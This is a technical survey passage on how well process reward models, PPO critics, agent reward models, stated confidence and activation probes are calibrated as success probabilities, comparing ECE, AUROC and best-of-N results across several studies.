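The most direct way to measure how far scores lie from true success probabilities is to have the generator that wrote a prefix complete it many times, then compare the share of completions that pass with the score. If a scorer gives a prefix 0.9 and two of eight completions pass, the score was probably far too high. Researchers who made this comparison found that process reward models mostly overestimate the chance of success. The value networks that guide reinforcement learning err in both directions, even though their labels avoid most of the distortions that affect process reward models.

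### How the comparison works

Park and colleagues made the comparison on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, in four steps:

1. The generator writes eight solutions to each problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Each solution yields one prefix per step: the first step, the first two steps, and so on.
3. The same generator writes eight rollouts from every prefix, and the checker grades them.
4. The process reward model scores the prefix, and the researchers compare this score with the share of the eight rollouts that passed.

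They repeated this for six open generators: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion, and two models with 7 and 8 billion that DeepSeek trained to imitate the long solutions of its R1 model. They tested three scorers, each with 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was the best small open scorer on a benchmark of process reward models, ReasonEval-7B rates steps for validity and redundancy, and Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B was trained on hard rollout labels. Extending the results below to much larger models would require further evidence.

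Almost all of the compute goes to the rollouts. Park and colleagues estimate that a typical solution has 20 or more steps, so testing one generator takes about 500 × 8 × 20 × 8 = 640,000 rollouts, and testing six takes nearly four million. However, rollouts from late prefixes are short, and one set of rollouts can be used to test any number of scorers. Eight rollouts per prefix are enough to estimate an average over thousands of prefixes, but too few to judge a single prefix.

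The result also depends on which prefixes are tested. A 40-step solution contributes eight times as many prefixes as a 5-step one, so long solutions weigh more in the average. All the prefixes come from the generator's ordinary output, so a good result wouldn't show that the scores are calibrated on the unusual prefixes that survive a beam search. And because each generator finishes only its own prefixes, the test doesn't measure calibration when a strong model finishes a weak model's draft.

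### Raw scores on MATH500

Before any correction, the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an ECE between 0.098 and 0.279, depending on the generator. Park and colleagues give exact ECE values only for this scorer and show the other two in plots. *Distributional Process Reward Models*, which shares an author with their paper and uses the data they released, has tables for all three. The table below combines the ECE values from both papers with the pass rates that Park and colleagues measured for single solutions to MATH500.

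| Generator | Pass rate | Qwen scorer, Park and colleagues | Qwen scorer, *Distributional Process Reward Models* | ReasonEval, same paper | Math-Shepherd, same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.440 | 0.480 | 0.342 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.388 | 0.357 | 0.246 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.211 | 0.195 | 0.116 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.283 | 0.208 | 0.134 |
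| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.188 | 0.183 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.171 | 0.098 | 0.035 |

The error is larger for weaker generators, with only one neighbouring pair (R1-Llama-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B) as an exception in Park and colleagues' column. They also measure how much of the error comes from overestimation, using a "positive Brier score" that counts the squared error only where the score exceeds the pass rate. Qiao and colleagues use the same measure. For the Qwen scorer, overestimates account for 71% to 92% of the Brier score, with the highest share for Llama-3.2-1B. Rollout noise can account for little of this, since it adds at most 0.031 to Brier scores that range from 0.101 to 0.241.

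Pass rates and ECE give a rough estimate of the mean scores behind these errors. On average, a generator's next steps leave its chance of success unchanged, so its mean pass rate over prefixes should be close to its pass rate on whole solutions, apart from the extra weight of long solutions. If the scores are too high at every level, the mean score is this pass rate plus the ECE, or about 0.50 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.90 for Qwen-2.5-7B. On this estimate, the Qwen scorer's mean score is about 0.4 lower for the weaker model's work, while the pass rate is 0.57 lower.

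Park and colleagues report ECE alongside a variant that gives every bin equal weight, however many prefixes it holds. For the raw scores on MATH500, the two measures agree to four decimal places for all six generators, which is unlikely unless the bins were equally full. One column may be a copy of the other, so these values call for some caution. The Brier scores, which don't depend on bins, show the same pattern.

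Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval as already calibrated to some extent. The later paper's results don't support this for the Llama generators, where ReasonEval's error of 0.480 is the highest in the table. Math-Shepherd has the lowest of the three errors in every row, which is surprising for a model trained on hard labels.

Math-Shepherd is the one clear exception to the tendency to overestimate success. With the two R1-distilled generators, 63% and 69% of its Brier score comes from scores that are too low. These generators write long solutions that often correct earlier mistakes. Math-Shepherd was trained on rollouts from an older model, so it may well give low scores to mistakes that the newer models later correct.

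### The same scorer with two different errors

The two papers pair the same Qwen scorer with the same six generators, and both compare its scores with the share of rollouts that succeed. They also rank the generators in the same order. But for every generator, the raw ECE in *Distributional Process Reward Models* is 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as in the other paper. For Llama-3.2-1B, the values are 0.440 and 0.279.

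Park and colleagues report results on MATH500, which comes from the test part of MATH, but the rows labeled "MATH500" in the later paper cover 500 problems from the training part. Those rows use all the prefixes in the calibration set that Park and colleagues released. Some generators may have seen these problems in training, but that would raise their pass rates and so reduce the overestimation. The rows also include the problems used to fit the later paper's corrections, but this can't affect the raw scores.

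Differences in binning can't be the main cause either, because the later paper's raw Brier scores, which need no bins, are also higher in every row (0.352 against 0.241 for Llama-3.2-1B). The later paper sorts scores into 12 equal-width bins, and a different number would change the ECE somewhat.

The AIME contest problems, which Llama-3.2-1B almost never solves, give the best evidence of why the two papers' results differ. When the pass rate is close to zero, the ECE is close to the mean score, which is 0.24 in one paper and 0.57 in the other. Differences in the rollouts could not produce that gap, so the two teams either computed the scores differently or averaged over different prefixes of the same solutions.

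The two papers may differ in how they combine step scores. If a prefix's four steps score 0.99, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9, the last score is 0.9, the lowest is 0.3 and the product is 0.25. Neither paper states which rule it used. If Park and colleagues took the minimum or the product and the later paper took the last score, the later paper's scores would be higher, and fewer of them would be too low.

The Brier scores fit this guess. The part that comes from underestimates is smaller in the later paper for all six generators, and it shrinks most for the R1-distilled ones, for example from 0.042 to 0.004 for R1-Qwen-7B. Their solutions are long, so taking a minimum or a product over the steps would lower their scores the most. A different prompt or choice of prefixes might produce a similar pattern, so this evidence is only circumstantial. For now, the ranking of the generators is much more reliable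 than any particular ECE. Anyone who wants to use a process reward model's score as a probability would have to repeat the comparison with their own rule for combining steps.

### Value networks trained by reinforcement learning

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm used to train language models. It trains a second network, the critic or value network, to predict the expected reward from each prefix of a solution. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the expected reward is the probability of success. PPO then makes a token more likely if the solution did better than the critic predicted, and less likely if it did worse.

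Critics are a useful comparison because their labels are close to ideal. A critic learns from single verdicts under squared error, which targets the true success probability. The verdicts are on completions from the same generator whose success it predicts. Its errors therefore can't be due to labels from a stronger model, thresholded labels, or judgements of individual steps. However, the generator keeps changing during training, so the critic is always a little out of date.

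Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested the critic of a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeekMath, on MATH. They estimated the success rate from each step using 256 rollouts, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 at most, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. It often rated nearly hopeless prefixes as good and promising ones as bad.

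In another test, the generator wrote five possible next steps from the same prefix, and the critic was checked on whether it gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than the 20% expected by chance. Many steps hardly change the probability of success, so some of these comparisons must have been close to ties. But near-ties can't be the whole explanation, because estimates from nine rollouts identified the best step with high accuracy in the same test.

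The critic's explained variance, the usual diagnostic, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which did not indicate a problem. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in outcomes the critic's predictions account for. A critic can score this high and still choose poorly among next steps, because much of that variation is between easy problems and hopeless ones. It can capture this variation without being able to distinguish between five continuations of one solution.

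The critic's 65% accuracy is also less impressive because most of the prefixes were clear cases. The nine-rollout estimates were within 0.05 of the true probability 70–90% of the time, although they can only be multiples of 1/9. When the true probability is 0.5, the nearest multiples are 0.444 and 0.556, and both miss by more than 0.05. The estimates could be this accurate only if most prefixes were nearly certain to pass or nearly certain to fail. Even on this set, the critic missed by more than 0.05 about a third of the time.

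The critic's error grew as solutions progressed, while the error of the rollout estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, but that later steps are too varied for memorization to work. The rollout estimates improve because outcomes vary less between completions of a longer prefix.

The remedy was to drop the critic and use nine rollouts per step during training. Each iteration took up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. The larger model still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took, and the smaller one in about one-third, so rollouts can be worth the extra computation even during training.

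A larger test two years later also found serious errors. In *TPPO*, Futing Wang, Chenxi Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and with their own variant of it, and compared the critics at five points in training. At each point, they sampled eight solutions to each of 64 training problems and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine positions between 10% and 90% of the way through every solution. The comparison used about 5.9 million rollouts in total.

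The PPO critic was tested on predicting whether the probability of success rises or falls from one marker to the next. It was right 50.3% of the time at the first test and 45.9% at the last, slightly worse than a coin toss. In one answer to a trigonometric equation, the generator wrongly claims that x = 0 is the only solution. The measured probability of success drops by 0.992 after that claim, but the critic's estimate rises by 0.036.

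Their variant changes how the critic builds its estimate. By Bayes' rule, each new token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × Pr(token | the solution will pass) / Pr(token | the solution will fail).

If a prefix has a 0.5 probability of passing and the next token is twice as common in passing continuations as in failing ones, the odds double from 1:1 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 0.67. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so the new critic outputs one change in log-odds per token and adds the changes up, instead of estimating each prefix from scratch.

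The most informative test held the generator fixed and trained three critics on its solutions. The standard critic correctly predicted the direction of change 50.5% of the time with squared error and 50.7% with cross-entropy. The additive critic did better, at 52.7% (95% confidence interval 51.7% to 53.8%), but this is only just above chance. Leaving out the changes that the rollouts measured least reliably raised these figures by at most about one percentage point. So neither a changing generator nor the choice between the two proper losses is the main reason for the failure.

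This modest improvement came with a large gain in training. The model averaged 45.9% on mathematics benchmarks with the new critic, compared with 37.5% with PPO. On contest problems, the new critic's estimates were also closer to the share of rollouts that succeeded at every position, but its error still grew towards the end of the solution, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found for their critic.

A critic can predict changes in the chance of success poorly and still be calibrated. For example, one that gave every prefix of a solution the problem's overall pass rate would be calibrated on average but could not predict any rise or fall. The 256-rollout comparison is the direct evidence that the values are wrong.

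### Why the scores are too high

The scores may be too optimistic because the scorers were trained on labels from a stronger model's rollouts. This is consistent with the errors in the table growing as the generators get weaker, but any scorer that can't identify the generator would show the same pattern, whatever its labels. If the labels are the cause, scorers should also underestimate success for generators stronger than the labelling model, as Math-Shepherd does for the R1-distilled models. These underestimates are better evidence for the explanation, although they come from one scorer and two generators.

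Thresholded (hard) labels must also inflate some scores. With eight rollouts, a scorer that learned them perfectly would overestimate the success probability by at most 0.65, when the true probability is 0.26. In some cases, Park and colleagues' histograms of the errors have a noticeable peak near 1, where the score is close to 1 and almost no rollouts pass. Thresholding alone can't produce that peak, even if noise in the rollout shares makes some errors larger. Math-Shepherd, which learned from thresholded labels, also has lower errors than the other two scorers. Thresholding probably contributes to the overestimation but doesn't fully explain it.

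The third explanation is that a score for step correctness is being interpreted as a probability of success. Correct opening steps on problems that are too hard for the generator would produce that peak.

In Park and colleagues' experiments with adaptive sampling, a rule scores the bare problem before the generator writes anything, then draws enough samples to give a 99% chance of at least one pass, according to that score. With the Qwen scorer's raw scores, the rule drew an average of 1.04 samples per MATH500 problem. Because it stops at one sample only if the score is at least 0.99, at least 96% of the problems must have had scores that high, although Llama-3.2-1B solves only 23% of them on a single attempt. A score of 0.99 would be reasonable as a rating of correctness, since a problem with no steps contains no mistakes, but it greatly overestimates the chance of success.

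This hint has other possible interpretations. With thresholded labels, a labelling model that solved a problem in only 44% of attempts would also produce a target of 0.99. A bare problem may also be an unusual input for a model that learned to rate steps. The same rule drew about five samples per problem when it used scores from ReasonEval, which also rates steps, so ReasonEval gave bare problems lower scores.

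The critics have none of these three problems and are still inaccurate, so better labels would not be enough to make a score trustworthy. But the critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues describe err in both directions, while process reward models err toward overestimating success. This suggests that the overestimation comes from what the process reward models' labels measure and whose rollouts produced them, not from a general tendency of networks that predict success. The comparison is loose, because the critics and the process reward models differ in much besides their labels.

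A cleaner experiment would keep the prefixes fixed and change only the model that finishes them. If the scores reflect a stronger model's chances of success, the overestimates should shrink as stronger models finish the same prefixes. If the scores reflect the correctness of steps, they should stay near 1 for prefixes without errors, even when no available model can finish them. Neither of the two papers on process reward models includes this experiment. A small version with two generators, 50 problems and Park and colleagues' other settings would need about 64,000 rollouts for each of the four combinations of writer and finisher, well under a tenth of the number used in their main comparison.

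## Ranking and calibration measured separately on finished solutions

Testing a scorer on finished solutions takes much less work than testing it on prefixes, because a single run of the checker determines each outcome. Researchers can use the same graded solutions to measure both how well the scorer ranks and how well it is calibrated. Those who measured both have found pairs of scorers that rank almost equally well although one has twelve times the calibration error of the other, and pairs in which the better-ranking scorer is the worse calibrated.

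### Scores with the same order but different values

Suppose a generator produces four solutions to one problem, and a scorer rates each one without access to the others. The scorer's ratings are calibrated over many problems. The last two columns show the square and the square root of each rating.

| Solution | Final answer | Score | Squared | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
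| B | 15 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| C | 15 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| D | 7 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Squaring the scores or taking their square roots preserves their order, so best-of-four returns solution A in every column. But if the four scores are equally common in a test set, squaring raises the ECE from zero to 0.195, and taking square roots raises it to 0.218.

Rules that use the values themselves can give different results when the scores are squared or replaced by their square roots. With the original scores, 15 wins the weighted vote that Kaiwen Wang and colleagues use, by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 to 0.6 for 12. With the squared scores, 12 wins by 0.36 to 0.25. A rule that accepts every solution scoring at least 0.5 accepts only A with the original scores, nothing after squaring, and A, B and C after taking square roots. Sampling budgets and rewards in reinforcement learning also depend on the values.

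A threshold needs calibrated scores only if someone chooses it to represent a probability, such as "at least an 80% chance". A developer with graded examples can instead choose the cutoff that accepts 5% of incorrect solutions. If all the scores are then squared, squaring the cutoff accepts the same solutions as before. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) tests reward models this way, setting each threshold to accept a target share of incorrect solutions and then measuring acceptance rates on other problems.

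Best-of-N depends on ranking attempts at the same problem well, while a system that answers only the half of the problems it is most confident about depends on ranking well across problems. AUROC over a whole test set mixes these two kinds of ranking. Suppose a generator passes 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% on the rest, and a scorer gives every attempt its problem's pass rate. This scorer is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90, but best-of-N with it is no better than picking an attempt at random.

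### How the ROC curve determines best-of-N accuracy

The ROC curve plots the share of correct solutions that score above a cutoff (the true positive rate, T) against the share of wrong solutions that do (the false positive rate, F), for every possible cutoff. AUROC is the area under this curve. Squaring the scores moves the cutoffs but leaves the curve unchanged.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that on any one problem, this curve and the generator's pass rate π completely determine the accuracy of two selection methods. One is best-of-N. The other is rejection sampling, in which the generator keeps writing solutions until one scores above the cutoff. For rejection sampling,

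accuracy = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F), and average number of samples = 1 / (πT + (1 − π)F).

For best-of-N with at least two samples,

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − π) ∫₀¹ [(1 − π)(1 − F) + π(1 − T(F))]ᴺ⁻¹ dF.

The expression in brackets is the chance that a new solution scores below a given cutoff. Its (N − 1)th power is the chance that a wrong solution with that score outscores all the others, and the integral averages this over the wrong solutions. With two samples, the formula reduces to π² + 2π(1 − π) × AUROC, so accuracy depends on the scorer only through AUROC. With many samples, accuracy depends on the slope m of the curve at its lower left end, where the cutoff is so strict that almost no wrong solutions pass. Both methods then approach an accuracy of mπ/(mπ + 1 − π), or 100% if some cutoff accepts correct solutions and no wrong ones.

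Two scorers with the same AUROC can therefore have very different limits. Suppose the generator passes 20% of the time and each scorer gives only a high or a low score, with ties broken at random. Scorer X gives the high score to 80% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Scorer Y gives it to 60% of correct solutions and none of the wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.8.

| Samples | Best-of-N accuracy with X | Best-of-N accuracy with Y |
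|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 48% | 67% |
| 64 | 50% | 100% |

The numbers that X and Y use for "high" and "low" don't enter the calculation. They could be calibrated probabilities or 0.99 and 0.98.

Rejection sampling reaches the limit sooner. With scorer X, sampling until a solution scores high takes 3.1 samples on average and gives a correct solution 50% of the time, compared with 36% for best-of-3. Best-of-3 draws all three samples even if the first is good, and must return one even if none is. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for the same average number of samples, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N whenever the ROC curve is concave, meaning that pass rates never fall as scores rise.

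They also prove that, with a concave curve, drawing more samples never makes best-of-N less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy decline beyond about 400 samples, which therefore implies that, on some problems, the solutions the verifier scored highest passed less often than those it scored just below them, and no increasing transformation of the scores could fix that.

To check the formulas, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions to each of a few grade-school questions and asked Qwen3 and Llama models to grade them from 0 to 10. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost identical for several graders up to three samples and then diverged. The predicted curves fit closely, but the same 1,000 solutions supplied both the ROC curves and the simulated selections, so this tests the formulas more than forecasting. Across the whole question set, a 4-billion-parameter grader matched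 a 32-billion-parameter one at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) bounds the same effect for a system that submits a random solution from those its verifier accepts. Compared with a verifier that accepts as many correct solutions but no wrong ones, the loss in success rate is at most the number of samples times the average false positive rate. If the verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong solutions, the loss is at most one percentage point with ten samples. With 1,000 samples, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and so guarantees nothing.

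### Reward models for software agents

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, measured ranking, calibration and usefulness in training on the same kind of scorer. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix by editing code, with tests to check each fix. The reward model reads the whole record of the agent's work and the final code change without running any code. It answers YES or NO, and its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The model has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active at a time, and it learned from records labelled by running the tests.

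The work began with an unexplained difference between two early versions of the verifier, A and B. In best-of-N selection, A raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. But when each served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. A's AUROC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third of B's.

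Shum and colleagues achieved a cleaner separation by keeping the amount of training data fixed and varying the ratio of successes to failures. They tested the resulting scorers on 32 attempts per issue by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solve 51.6% and 67.0% of the issues in a single attempt.

| Successes : failures in training | ECE, Flash | ECE, Max | AUROC, Flash | AUROC, Max | Best-of-32, Flash | Best-of-32, Max |
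|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

Between the first row and the last, the ECE more than quadruples for both agents, while AUROC falls by less than 0.03 and best-of-32 accuracy by less than two points. A shift in the base rate probably explains much of the rise in ECE. A proper loss pulls the average score towards the pass rate in the training data, which is only 11% at a ratio of 1:8. If the average score stayed at 11% on Max's attempts, the ECE would be about 0.56, close to the measured 0.541. The shift doesn't explain everything, though, because calibration is worse at 1:2 than at 1:4 for both agents.

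Similarly, gains in best-of-N levelled off at around 25,000 training examples, but larger sets continued to improve calibration and the separation between successes and failures. A model trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, seven times that of a model trained on 100,000.

Using the finished model to choose among 32 attempts raised Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. An older scorer, the SWE-Gym verifier, had almost the same AUROC on Flash's attempts (0.776 against 0.783), but selecting with it gave 51.2%, no improvement. Dorner and colleagues' theory allows such a gap. The older scorer's short context may also contribute, since it accepts only 32,000 tokens, and just 12.5% of the records fit within that limit in Shum and colleagues' test of context lengths.

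The final training experiment compared several rewards. Adding the model's score to the test result produced an agent that solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. Under this combined reward, a solved issue always receives at least 1 and an unsolved one at most 1, so an inaccurate score can't give a failure a higher reward than a success, but it can when the score is the only reward. The next table shows how agents trained with each reward performed on other test sets.

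| Reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM score | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM score only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Score from a poorly calibrated model | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The last row shows a large loss, but poor calibration may not have caused it. The poorly calibrated model also had a lower AUROC, and it was trained on 5,000 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. Verifiers A and B also differed in their training data. The results do show that a scorer's best-of-N accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

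Shum and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that calibrated scores give the same average training update as the true outcomes would, but their argument assumes too much. A constant score equal to the pass rate is calibrated, yet the agent can't learn from it because identical rewards produce no update on average. Some miscalibration is also harmless. Their training algorithm, GSPO, standardizes rewards within each group of attempts at the same task, so if the score were the whole reward, adding 0.2 to every score or halving every score would not change the updates. One could isolate the effect of calibration by training one agent on a good scorer's outputs and another on the squares of those outputs, which have the same AUROC.

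### Stated confidence in generated code

A language model can also score its own solution by stating how confident it is. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four sets of programming problems and seven of mathematics, using Qwen3-8B trained with several methods, including GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewards only correct answers. RLCR also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. DCPO rewards the answer and the confidence separately, and its target for the confidence is a mixture of the outcome and the average accuracy of the model's attempts at that problem.

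The table gives their averages for code over three training runs. For the last row, they averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probabilities the DCPO model assigned to them, instead of using the single number it wrote.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | Stated | 45.5% | 0.690 | 0.418 | 0.395 |
| GRPO | Stated | 58.1% | 0.753 | 0.182 | 0.205 |
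| RLCR | Stated | 55.3% | 0.815 | 0.075 | 0.146 |
| DCPO | Stated | 57.6% | 0.776 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| DCPO | Average over digits | 57.6% | 0.849 | 0.152 | 0.152 |

The two DCPO rows share the same model and accuracy figures and differ only in how the confidence was read. Averaging over digits raised the AUROC by 0.073 and did not change the ECE. The stated confidences cluster on a few values, with half of all solutions sharing the highest one, and AUROC counts each tie between a correct and an incorrect solution as half an error. Averaging breaks these ties without changing the typical score much.

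In the last row, DCPO ranks solutions somewhat better than RLCR but has twice the calibration error. The difference in AUROC is about the size of the variation between training runs, while the difference in ECE is much larger than that variation. The Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.152 and 0.146.

The form of DCPO's reward may explain part of its calibration error. Fan and colleagues define the penalty as the absolute distance to the target, and the expected absolute error is minimized by the median target rather than the mean. Suppose a problem's attempts pass 70% of the time and the target weights the outcome and the group average equally. The target is then 0.85 after a pass and 0.35 after a failure. Because passes are more common, the report that minimizes the expected penalty is 0.85 rather than the true pass rate of 0.7. At a pass rate of 30%, the best report is 0.15.

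RLCR was better calibrated than DCPO, but its most confident code solutions passed less often. Among the most confident half of each model's solutions, 86.3% of DCPO's passed, compared with 80.9% of RLCR's. Across all solutions, DCPO was only about two points more accurate. The study's own method, CREDO, takes confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and reached 88.5%. It also gave 932 usable thresholds on code, compared with 10 for DCPO's stated confidence, so a user could choose much more precisely how many solutions to keep.

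### An internal probe on contest mathematics

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested another source of scores, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed. It used the activations just before the final answer to predict whether that answer would be correct. They trained it on 3,999 MATH problems and tested it on 145 harder problems from the AIME and AMC contests, with four solutions to each.

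They ran the test on the original Qwen3-8B and on a version they had trained with DCPO to state calibrated confidence. For each measure, they compared the probe with the best of several other scores, so the comparison score in the AUROC column sometimes differs from the one in the ECE column.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Best other AUROC | Probe ECE | Best other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probabilities) | 0.083 | 0.270 (recalibrated token probabilities) |
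| Trained with DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 (token probabilities) | 0.143 | 0.125 (recalibrated stated confidence) |

On the original model, the probe is better at both ranking and calibration. On the DCPO-trained model, it ranks better than any other score, but recalibrated stated confidence has a slightly lower ECE. The probe ranks better on the DCPO-trained model than on the original but has a higher calibration error, although the two models wrote different solutions.

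The ranking advantage on the DCPO model is fairly secure, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.109 from resampling whole problems. The calibration result is weaker. The two ECE values differ by 0.018, but the paper reports a difference of 0.040. Even a perfectly calibrated scorer would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 on 580 solutions in 15 groups, if its scores were spread evenly. Sarfati and colleagues also recalibrated the stated confidence but describe no such step for the probe. Recalibrating both would make the comparison fairer.

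The same study contains the reverse case, on questions about future events. A probe on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model had nearly the same AUROC as the model's stated confidence (0.756 versus 0.758) but a lower ECE (0.044 versus 0.093).

### Training on one generator's record or on many

The mathematics of shared scores suggests that a scorer needs information about the generator. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) included the generator's name in the scorer's input. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to predict whether a response is correct, using past responses from either one generator or eight. Most of their questions were general-knowledge questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice set, and TriviaQA, a quiz set. They also used Spider, where the generator translates a question into an SQL database query.

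| Test | Generator | AUROC, one generator | AUROC, eight generators | ECE, one generator | ECE, eight generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 | 0.017 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| Spider | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Spider | Llama3.1-8B | 0.901 | 0.929 | 0.028 | 0.023 |

Training on records from many generators improved ranking every time. Calibration got better in two rows and worse in two, by less than 0.01 each time. It had little room to improve, since a scorer trained on the target generator's own record already had an ECE below 0.04. The volume of training data, as well as its variety, may have contributed to the ranking gain, because Xiao and colleagues' eight-generator model saw about eight times as many examples as any single-generator model.

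The widest gap between ranking and calibration in these studies comes from the same Spider test. When a model without fine-tuning is asked whether Llama3.1-8B's query is correct, the probability it gives to "yes" has an AUROC of 0.891, only 0.010 below that of the single-generator scorer. Its ECE, however, is 0.352, compared with 0.028 for the scorer. So the model could rank these queries nearly as well before training, and training mostly corrected the scale of its probabilities.

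Llama3-70B had no advantage over Qwen2.5-72B in predicting whether its own answers would be correct. Xiao and colleagues trained both models to predict, without seeing the response, whether Llama3-70B would answer a question correctly. Llama3-70B was right 77.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 78.2%. Nothing in these tests requires the scorer and the generator to be the same model. However, none of the tests involves long solutions to contest problems, where judging an answer is much harder.

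### Scorers tested only for ranking

Much of the published evidence on separately trained scorers of finished math solutions concerns only ranking. Cobbe et al. and Lightman et al. judged their models by how often the selected solution was correct. *Give Up to Get More* reports AUROC and acceptance rates for its reward models. A scorer can do well on any of these measures however poorly calibrated it is, so a good result does not justify reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of passing.

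Kaiwen Wang and colleagues judge their value model by the accuracy of search and voting. A weighted vote uses the values of the scores, so it indirectly tests their scale. With 256 solutions per contest problem, voting was 43.2% accurate when weighted by the value model's scores, 40.6% when weighted by scores from a comparison model trained on the same data, and 39.7% when unweighted. This doesn't establish that the value model's scores are calibrated, because the model may only have ranked solutions better.

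### Which metric answers which question

Even a calibration test on all graded solutions leaves out the ones that matter most to a system using best-of-N, because pooled calibration can fail under selection. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) addresses this by also computing ECE and the Brier score on only the highest-scoring solution to each problem. A developer would choose among the measures according to the decision at hand:

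| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Which of N attempts at a problem should the system return? | Best-of-N accuracy at the N it will use |
| Would more samples help? | The ROC curve for each problem, near zero false positives |
| Which problems should the system answer, if it answers a fixed share? | Accuracy on the share it keeps |
| Do 80% of all solutions scored 0.8 pass? | Reliability table and ECE on all graded solutions |
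| Do 80% of returned solutions scored 0.8 pass? | The same, on returned solutions only |
| How close are the scores to the outcomes overall? | Brier score, next to that of the best constant score |
| Will the score work as a training reward? | A training run, since best-of-N accuracy did not predict the result for verifiers A and B |

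## Experiments that refit scores into probabilities

A scorer that ranks well but gives scores that are too high may need only a correction. Developers fit the correction by running rollouts on a few hundred problems and comparing the share that pass with the scores. The simplest corrections adjust one parameter, and the most elaborate retrain the scorer. On problems similar to those used for fitting, the two most developed methods lowered the ECE of the Qwen scorer for all six generators in the earlier comparison, though in some cases by only about a tenth. Similar refits of other scorers sometimes raised their ECE.

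### Corrections based on the score alone

A process reward model typically computes two numbers, called logits, for the labels "good" and "bad". If d is the first minus the second, the score is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so d is the logarithm of the odds. Temperature scaling divides d by a constant T:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).

With T = 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). A higher T brings every score closer to 0.5. The developer chooses the T with the lowest Brier score on the calibration data, and a few hundred independent cases are plenty to fit one parameter. However, changing T leaves a score of 0.5 where it is and cannot move any other score across 0.5, so it cannot correct prefixes that score 0.9 but pass only 30% of the time. Platt scaling, an older method, also adds a constant to d, which avoids this limit.

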